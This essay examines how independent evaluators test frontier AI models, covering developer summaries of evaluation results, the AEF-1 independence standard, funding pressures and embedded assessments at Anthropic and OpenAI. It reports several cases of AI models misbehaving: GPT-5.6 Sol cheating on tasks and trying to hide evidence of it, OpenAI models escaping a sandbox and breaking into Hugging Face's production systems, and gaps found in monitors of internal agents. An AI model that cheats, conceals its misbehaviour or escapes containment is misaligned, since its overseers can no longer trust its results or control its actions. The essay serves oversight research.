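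OpenAI also suggested that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training that makes the model more persistent. This may be right, but METR did not argue this. OpenAI marked the explanation as its own belief, but it appears in the middle of the summary, so a hasty reader could still attribute it to METR.

Both accounts conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. In support, OpenAI's summary cites other evaluation results and incident reports, but not the long-term trend that METR also relied on. METR had used the incident reports mainly to judge whether OpenAI would notice dangerous misalignment. The summary also omits METR's warning that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, and METR's note on OpenAI's right to block publication.

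OpenAI links to METR's post as the "full report", but METR headed it "Summary". The post is a better guide to the result than OpenAI's summary, but another evaluator couldn't repeat the work from it because it doesn't give the cheating rate, the number of trials or the token budget.

The card reports that AISI found attempted cheating in 12% of samples from its cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5, but METR had found an unusually high rate. Both findings can be correct, because the tasks were different and the definitions of cheating may have been too. A reader would need both definitions to know whether the findings conflict.

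OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work lists the model's highest scores on four biology tests, each from whichever configuration did best. It omits a less flattering result. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows that the model refused 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. According to the card, SecureBio tested with the biological content filters off. If they were also off for BioTIER, the 66% reflects only the model's own refusals, and comparing it with results from models tested with filters on would be unfair.

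A developer's summary can also be informative. The one on Irregular's hacking tests gives the counts behind the percentages. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the easy challenges was 11%, nearly twice GPT-5.5's 6%, but the counts are only 5 of 44 and 3 of 44, so a reader can see that the difference could easily be due to chance.

When the system card contains the only account, the developer chooses which findings to include and how to word them, and the evaluator may need the developer's approval to publish a correction. A separate report can also show how the evaluation changed the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with the biological classifiers off, refused only 2.1% of requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. Earlier models had refused all such requests in similar tests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an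 updated version that refused 100%. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Disclosing all these results lets readers see the fault that SecureBio found without mistaking it for a fault in the released product.

SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report to OpenAI on 13 November, four days before the model's release. It published its own account on 2 December. Its full technical report includes a review of the work against AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations.

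### A result stated badly and well

Suppose that an evaluator tests an invented model, Orion 3, and publishes this:

> In an independent test of virology troubleshooting, Orion 3 scored 48%. Human experts averaged 55%. The model therefore does not have expert-level ability.

A better report of the same test might read:

> From 3 to 7 March, the evaluator tested whether Orion 3 could match experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. It used the 1 March checkpoint, with content filters off and refusal training on. The model attempted each of 120 private questions five times, at high reasoning effort, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and no internet access. It scored 48% (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%), counting refusals as wrong answers. It refused 24 questions all five times. On the other 96 it scored 60% (51% to 69%), while 12 virologists with PhDs averaged 54% on the same questions.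 Doubling the budget from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens raised the overall score by 4 points, so a larger budget might raise it further. These results do not rule out expert-level ability. A second institute read the questions and confirmed the answer key. The developer checked the draft for errors and confidential information. This review changed no conclusions, but the evaluator removed one sentence about the model's design at the developer's request.

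The refusals make the biggest difference. The first version treats them as a lack of ability, but the model did at least as well as the experts on the questions it answered, so someone who got past its refusals might get expert-level help. Even without the refusal data, the confidence interval would have cast doubt on the first conclusion, because it includes the experts' average of 55%. The effect of the larger budget is another reason not to treat 48% as the model's limit.

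A second evaluator would need the test dates and the checkpoint to repeat the test, though neither would change a reader's view of this result. The second evaluator would also need the questions, prompts and code, which the first evaluator could share privately.

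## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator that discloses every setting may still have reasons to please the developer. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call an evaluation independent if the evaluator can choose its methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and model access. They also require the evaluator to be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time.

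An evaluator can be independent in some ways and not in others. METR took no payment for its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, but METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Readers therefore learn more by checking separately who owns the evaluator, who pays it, what ties its staff have to AI companies, who designs the tests, who controls publication, and how much the evaluator will need the developer's cooperation in future.

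### How pressure can change a result

A developer that controlled an evaluator could choose its managers and set its budget, and the staff would soon learn which findings were unwelcome. Control by a rival developer creates the opposite risk, because the rival gains when the tested model looks weak or dangerous. An evaluator that owns shares in the developer has a reason to be lenient, because a bad report may lower the shares' value. Anthropic said in October that its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

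If a fee depends on the findings, the evaluator has a reason to distort them. An ordinary fee creates milder pressure, because the evaluator hopes for another contract. Developers usually choose their own evaluators, and that choice can bias the published results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators define cheating slightly differently, and the cheating rates they measure for the same model are spread around 20% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the developer chooses the evaluator with the lowest rate, the published figure will typically be about 15%.

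Staff ties to a developer mostly matter in borderline decisions. An employee of the evaluator may hope for a job at the developer, or may have to criticise former colleagues. METR's reviewers decide which suspicious trials to count as cheating, and their decisions cut GPT-5.4's estimated time horizon from 13 hours to 6. A reviewer who gave the developer the benefit of the doubt in a few close cases could change such a result substantially without noticing any bias. But former employees of a developer know how its systems work and where to look for problems, so an evaluator that refused to hire them would lose expertise.

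A developer can influence the design of an evaluation by choosing the questions or, less directly, by supplying the evidence. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access. An evaluator that relies mainly on the developer's evidence can interpret it freely but may not notice what is missing.

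Another evaluator can also control the design. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by government institutes, led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running any models. They distinguish between contributing tasks and setting the framework, which includes deciding what counts as harm and how to score it. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, no team that designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and model access had more than partial independence. This finding partly follows from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to continue without a provider's consent. It still points to a kind of dependence that a check of ownership and fees would miss.

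The right to control publication varies even between the same two organisations. Anthropic could edit METR's text on Mythos 5.1. In October, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed no conclusions. Anthropic had less control over METR's November study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

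Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk. The November study therefore lost far more material than the October review, even though its terms were better. This makes the number of redactions a poor measure of independence. Readers of the November study know that they can't check much of METR's reasoning, but a veto could have kept them from seeing the October review at all.

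A veto over publication does the most damage when a developer hires several evaluators. Suppose half of all new models have a certain dangerous ability, and an evaluator misses it in 20% of the models that have it and never raises a false alarm. After one favourable report, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to about 17% (0.1/0.6). Now suppose the developer secretly hires three such evaluators, whose misses are independent, and publishes one favourable report if it gets any. At least one evaluator will miss the ability in about 49% of dangerous models (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>), so the chance that a model with a published favourable report is dangerous is about 33%, even though the report could be identical to the one in the first case.

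The need for future access puts pressure even on an evaluator that takes no money. Donors can replace a lost fee, but only the developer can supply its unreleased model. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could end their access, even if the company never censors them. Others have warned that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator might respond by softening a sentence or by not proposing a test that the developer would dislike, and either choice would leave little evidence.

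### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

Several of these pressures affected FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which OpenAI and Epoch AI reported very different scores for o3. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score. OpenAI owned the problems it had commissioned and had access to most of them, with their solutions. Some mathematicians who wrote problems later said they hadn't known that OpenAI would have access that other developers lacked.

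Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch AI from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

Training on the problems would have inflated OpenAI's scores, but a developer with the solutions can gain an advantage even if it keeps a promise not to train on them. It can run the benchmark as often as it likes during development and choose the checkpoint or harness that scores highest, while its competitors have to wait for Epoch AI's results. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought at the time that OpenAI's score was honest, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems,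 and differences in harness and computing power remain a better explanation for the gap between the two o3 scores.

Epoch AI later set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have, and now states alongside its results what OpenAI funded and can see. It also promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they join future projects. When it added the much harder Tier 4 in 2025, it disclosed OpenAI's role from the start and withheld 20 of the 48 private problems from OpenAI.

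Withholding some problems from OpenAI lets Epoch AI check whether the company's models do suspiciously well on the problems it has seen. The check is weak for Tier 4 because OpenAI has seen only 28 problems and has not seen only 20. If a model solves about half of each group, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is about 15 percentage points. The gap would have to be almost 30 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the comparison could detect wholesale memorisation but not a modest advantage.

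### AEF-1 clause by clause

On 4 December 2025, eleven months after Besiroglu's explanation of the FrontierMath affair, a group of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum released AEF-1, a standard with general rules for relationships between evaluators and developers. Transluce's *Governance* page describes the Forum as a network that Transluce founded and chairs. SecureBio helped develop the standard, and so did METR staff, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025).

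The evaluator applies AEF-1 to one evaluation at a time and answers a checklist at the end of the document. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, the evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internals. It also needs enough time, enough computing power for exploratory tests, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the work.

Section 2.2, on ownership and control, requires that the "system provider", usually the developer, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". An evaluation that breaks this rule doesn't meet the standard, however good its methods are.

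Section 2.4 deals with weaker conflicts, and mostly requires disclosure instead of banning them. The general rule is that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Item 3 covers equity stakes, including any that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. Item 5 covers members of the evaluation team who are also employed by the developer or one of its direct competitors. An evaluator with such a team member could still comply if it told readers.

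The standard also covers payment and publication, and SecureBio's published principles describe how it meets these requirements. SecureBio asks some companies to pay for their assessments and takes no funding for other assessments. It discloses which arrangement applied and never accepts funding contingent on the results. It controls the analysis and writes its own public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can identify confidential business information for redaction, but they may not hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

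These rules would have put METR in a stronger position than it had under the veto it accepted in October. They don't help an organisation that can't get access. Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator has enough access to carry out an evaluation. A developer can therefore work only with fully compliant evaluators and still refuse access to the one it fears most.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of the AEF-1 standard. Transluce applied it to an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health, and METR applied it to its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. All three helped create AEF-1, so their adoption shows that it is workable for them but is weak evidence that other evaluators or developers will accept it.

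### What SecureBio adds

SecureBio follows several practices that go beyond AEF-1, most of which protect its tests from developers. It keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on its other tasks. It uses canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that make leaked tasks easier to find. When it runs its other private tests for a developer, it doesn't share solutions or scoring information, and it forbids developers to train on any part of its evaluations.

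SecureBio keeps a holdout set from every developer, much as Epoch AI now withholds problems from OpenAI. SecureBio's contracts forbid companies from training on the questions they receive but can't prevent it. The holdout set can reveal a breach if training raises the model's score on the shared questions but not on the withheld ones.

SecureBio also gives developers only overall statistics, so that they can't work out which tasks to improve on. But when a developer disputes a result, the two sides can't compare their results task by task. A third organisation that both sides trusted could hold the detailed results and compare them.

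SecureBio's other additions mostly concern publication. Where public disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, to prevent the developer from taking its findings out of context. Withholding some findings is reasonable in biology, but SecureBio itself decides when to do so, based on its list of prompts that models ought to refuse or on advice from experts in universities, civil society and government. It also promises to publish corrections if it finds an error or changes its mind, and reserves the right to refuse work if protections against harmful use of its tests are inadequate.

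### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticized the Forum and its standard in two articles in late 2026. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the Forum's twelve members are closely tied to the industry they evaluate, because billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Under METR's own policy, the test for a conflict of interest is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of it would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies that test to the whole group and asks readers to imagine BP and Shell in place of the AI companies.

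People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. In reply, Bak-Coleman published a second article on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). In it, Bak-Coleman looks for gaps in the standard's text and complains that the standard ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields.

Item 5 has the gap Bak-Coleman describes. It covers only people who work for both organisations at the same time, so it misses someone who left the developer last month, recently advised it or has a job offer from it. The journal PNAS, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The general rule in section 2.4 could cover all these cases, but only if the evaluator recognises them as conflicts.

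Bak-Coleman's examples show that evaluators don't always treat such cases the same way. One person on METR's November study was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's evidence for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, which went beyond what item 5 required. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR later contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which evaluated OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman found no mention of the earlier job in that report's AEF-1 checklist. There is no sign that either tie changed a finding, but the Forum could fix the gap by adding a sentence that asks about jobs, consulting and offers over the past few years.

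The criticism about competitors is also correct, because section 2.2 bars control only by the developer under test. If a rival controlled the evaluator, section 2.4 would require disclosure of any equity stake, but the evaluation could still meet the standard. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. An investment doesn't necessarily bring control, and the announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any, so Goodfire illustrates the risk but doesn't prove that a rival has controlled an evaluator. The Forum's open letter is stricter than AEF-1 because it rules out ownership or governance by frontier AI companies in general, which would include rivals. The Forum could add that wording to the standard.

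On family ties, AEF-1 addresses direct equity held by a spouse, spousal equivalent or dependant. Bak-Coleman imagines a brother and sister who found an AI company together. The brother gives his sister his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation, and she offers him a well-paid job while he is evaluating her company. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal this. The criticism is fair, but no list can include every friend and relative, and neither can the medical journals' policy that Bak-Coleman compares favourably with AEF-1, which is only about a page long. Asking about all close relatives would catch the most serious cases, and the general rule would have to cover the rest.

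Donors with stakes in AI companies are a harder problem. Section 2.2 is about control by the developer, so it doesn't cover a donor who merely owns shares in the developer. Bak-Coleman objects that the standard lets such stakes go undisclosed. Their likely effect on results is unclear. A donor with shares gains financially from favourable reports, but many people fund AI safety work because they fear a catastrophe, and they may be more impressed by alarming findings. Readers could allow for either bias if evaluators published their main donors' known holdings. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that public trust depends on the structure as well as on individuals' intentions.

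Bak-Coleman is also right that AEF-1 cannot remove the pressure on evaluators to protect their future access. Disclosure hardly helps, because every evaluator that hopes to test the next model has the same conflict and would have to make the same disclosure. The Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation by developers, including funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. A contract that guaranteed access to the next few models would help more, since the developer would have to break it to punish the evaluator. The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses access for the Commission's own evaluations.

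The criticisms show that AEF-1 works better as a minimum than as proof of independence. Most concern missing questions, which the Forum could add without changing the standard's structure. The exceptions are donors' interests and future access, where the remedy depends on who provides the money and the models.

### Ways to pay for evaluations

Each source of funding gives someone the power to withdraw it.

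| Source | Who can withdraw it | Main pressure on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's fee | The developer under test | To win the next contract |
| Free tokens and model access | The developer under test | To avoid findings that could end the arrangement |
| Philanthropy | Donors | To share the donors' view of the risks, or to spare companies in which they have a stake |
| Government | Ministers and legislators | To suit national or political aims |
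| Pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | To satisfy whoever appoints them |

Charging developers fees is the simplest way to fund evaluations, because the company that creates the risk pays for the test. It also creates the most direct form of dependence, particularly for a small evaluator with few clients. Fixed payment in advance removes the incentive to please the client during the current evaluation, but not the hope of another contract. The share of an evaluator's income that comes from each developer therefore matters more than whether it accepts fees at all. An evaluator can afford to lose a client that provides 5% of its income, but may have to dismiss staff if it loses one that provides 60%.

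Free computing power is easy to overlook as a source of dependence because no money changes hands. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided METR with access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Losing one company's support could therefore disrupt work unrelated to that company. Adan and colleagues consider provider credits only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. They consider a philanthropic grant to be under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts.

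Grants run out, however. In a call for proposals that closed in 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, expected to give between $200,000 and $5 million over six months to two years. An evaluator on a one-year grant would soon have to think about renewal. If several evaluators depend on the same donor, they may all neglect risks that the donor considers unimportant. Longer grants and a wider range of donors would reduce both problems.

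Government money frees evaluators from relying on companies and donors for funding. But CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones on behalf of a government that has an interest in the outcome, and a new government can change an institute's priorities. A state evaluator may also need a developer's consent to test a model. After the July incident, eWeek reported that Anthropic had kept its latest Claude model out of the UK's pre-release testing, though the incident had given the company safety reasons for caution.

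A pooled fund would collect money from the whole industry and use it to pay evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rely on the companies' own tests or on assessors that the companies select. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* uses the TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began by inspecting steam boilers, as its model. It argues for creating such institutions before a disaster makes them necessary.

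*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting funds and distributing them as separate problems, and distribution is probably more important for independence. If developers paid into a fund but still chose their evaluators from an approved list, lenient evaluators would continue to get more work. In the earlier example, the published cheating rate would still drift towards 15%. If the fund assigned evaluators at random, the expected rate would be 20%, the average of all five. Because a biology specialist shouldn't have to assess hacking, the fund could draw at random from the qualified evaluators in each field.

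The way a fund collects money can also undermine it. If contributions were voluntary, a company could leave after a bad report. A compulsory charge based on revenue or on the computing power used in training would prevent this, though it would probably need a law. The fund's managers would also need to be independent of the largest contributors, or the conflict of interest would move from the evaluator to the fund. If these conditions were met, a pooled fund would be the best of the five for pre-release testing. It would still need to be combined with a right of access, because funding an evaluator does not entitle it to test an unreleased model.

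### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an evaluator with secure funding and guaranteed access depends on the developer's employees to explain how internal systems work, answer questionnaires and mention problems that an outsider wouldn't know to ask about. For example, METR learned from OpenAI that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to hide evidence of misbehaviour, which METR would have had little chance of discovering by testing the model from outside.

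Contact of this kind became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

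The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

These accounts don't establish whether the researchers broke a legitimate rule. OpenAI can reasonably protect trade secrets and customers' data even when it works with an outside evaluator, and an employee authorised to talk to METR may not be authorised to share everything. But if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI dismissed someone over how they conducted a conversation that the evaluation required.

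Other employees may become more cautious whichever side is right. Suppose an engineer knows of a failed safety test that is missing from the material METR has received. If the engineer isn't sure whether the rules allow them to mention it, keeping quiet is now the safer choice. METR would then unknowingly draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, and could truthfully report that OpenAI had redacted nothing.

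AEF-1's clauses on ownership, payment and staff conflicts would not reveal this problem, because it concerns the developer's employees, not the evaluator's. A written agreement could reduce it by specifying what those employees may discuss with the evaluator and protecting them from punishment for doing so in good faith. The evaluator could also ask several employees the same questions separately and report whether managers or lawyers were present. An evaluator that relies on a single interview, as METR partly did for Mythos 5.1, has no second account to compare with the first.

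## Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator works on the developer's own systems, usually in its offices, and can question its staff directly. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call this access "employee-like" in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. It is roughly the access a company gives its own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend.

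### What an evaluator can see from inside

In ordinary pre-release testing, an evaluator usually sends prompts to a checkpoint for a few weeks at most. An evaluator working inside the company can also examine models that the developer keeps for internal use only. Testing the public product reveals little about these models.

Training records can show when a model's bad behavior began and what encouraged it. If a finished model cheats on programming tests, its transcripts reveal the cheating, but only the training records can show that the scorer had been rewarding the same trick for weeks. An evaluator also needs to see the model's internal permissions and how the company monitors it, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous if it can change the company's code. Staff can explain what the documents leave out, such as why the company abandoned a test.

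METR made the first attempt in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a sandbox during internal testing and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

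Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, partly so that evaluators can check whether a fix has worked. Short visits often end too soon for that. In a separate three-week exercise, METR and Redwood found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the gaps that affected production systems, but METR has not verified this.

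Embedding evaluators also creates risks for the developer. People who work on site will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and may find misconduct that leads to lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and restricting by contract which jobs they can take afterwards. They also recommend that the developer give evaluators any further information they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain.

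### The September pledges and the banking precedent

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, which cites the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

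Charnock and colleagues list other industries with on-site inspections, including nuclear power, meat production, and food and drug manufacturing. These precedents suggest that a company can admit inspectors without losing control of its secrets. But American bank examiners and nuclear inspectors get their access from the law, and a bank can't send its examiners away because it dislikes their report. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Charnock and colleagues would partly make up for this by letting evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to a government body.

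On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluation. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They are not owned or governed by frontier developers, have no other significant business with them, and accept no reward that depends on their findings.
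2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them explain where their conclusions differ.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers may redact only to protect a few critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a time limit. Evaluators can speak directly to the board.
4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings or reasonable choices of method, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
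5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one talks with staff. Customers' sensitive data can be an exception.

Some of the signatories work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which would benefit if developers accepted these conditions. The conditions are still a useful standard for comparison because the Forum published them before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their arrangements.

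On 22 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had named four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but a developer could use an open-ended delay to hold back bad news.

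### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it couldn't publish all the information relevant to its safety work, so it would let evaluators see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team received company equipment and workspace. The team has almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). This level of access comes close to the letter's fifth condition. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also reports, but it can require some redactions.

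OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities for this work and examine the run's checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, according to the announcement as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

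Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the other two agreements. The table compares them with METR's arrangement at Anthropic, including the terms of METR's November study there.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, including a study of how far AI speeds up research | Whether models undermine their own or their successors' alignment or control, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
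| Length | Ongoing; the November study took eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six; the equivalent of about two and a half full-time on the November study | Six | Chosen by Transluce and approved by OpenAI |
| Payment and resources | No payment for the November study; free tokens, equipment and workspace | OpenAI provides tools and computing power | No payment; OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace |
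| Access | Internal tools and systems, almost as broad as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints and training records; monitoring systems; approved staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning traces; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
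| Employee statements | About fifteen interviews for the November study, with the same redaction right | Publishable only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo establishes the facts independently | No staff interviews among the published terms |
| Recourse in a dispute | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo can explain publicly how the limits affected its work | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board safety committee; Transluce can also approach the committee directly |

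OpenAI calls its formal confirmation of an employee's statement an attestation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test. Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation or look for proof in the records. If OpenAI declines and the records don't prove the claim, Apollo can't publish it. Apollo can only report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

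The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But an evaluator often needs interviews most when records are missing, and in those cases OpenAI decides whether readers learn what the engineer said. A fairer rule would let Apollo publish an unconfirmed statement, labelled as disputed, next to OpenAI's reply. Confidential details could still be removed.

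Transluce accepted a different limit. It can test at least one internal-only model but can publish results only on released models. An oversight body, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will see the unredacted findings. But if Transluce found that a test worked well on released models and failed on an internal one, the public would learn only that it worked on the released models. Transluce can say if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which would at least warn readers that something was missing.

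### How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November is the fullest public result of embedded work so far. METR asked how much faster Anthropic's models are improving than before, and how much of the change comes from AI doing research that people used to do. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, progress could speed up further and leave less time to find and fix dangers.

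The METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed staff and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI in research. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic also shared scores for internal models and forecasts of a future model's results.

The published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

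| Analysis | Recent growth as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same question with other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a year brings almost two years' worth of past progress. The second row shows that the acceleration almost disappears with some analysis choices, so it would be risky to rely on the confidence interval alone. METR says the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

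Including internal models noticeably changes the main estimate. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's previous published figure was about 1.7, and that someone looking only at released models could argue that the underlying pace had hardly changed. An outside evaluator working from public scores could therefore have missed much of the acceleration, even with correct statistics.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, a simple reading is that AI adds 0.8 of the old rate and other factors add 0.2, so Anthropic would still be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the change in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also concluded that AI can't yet make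 highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life".

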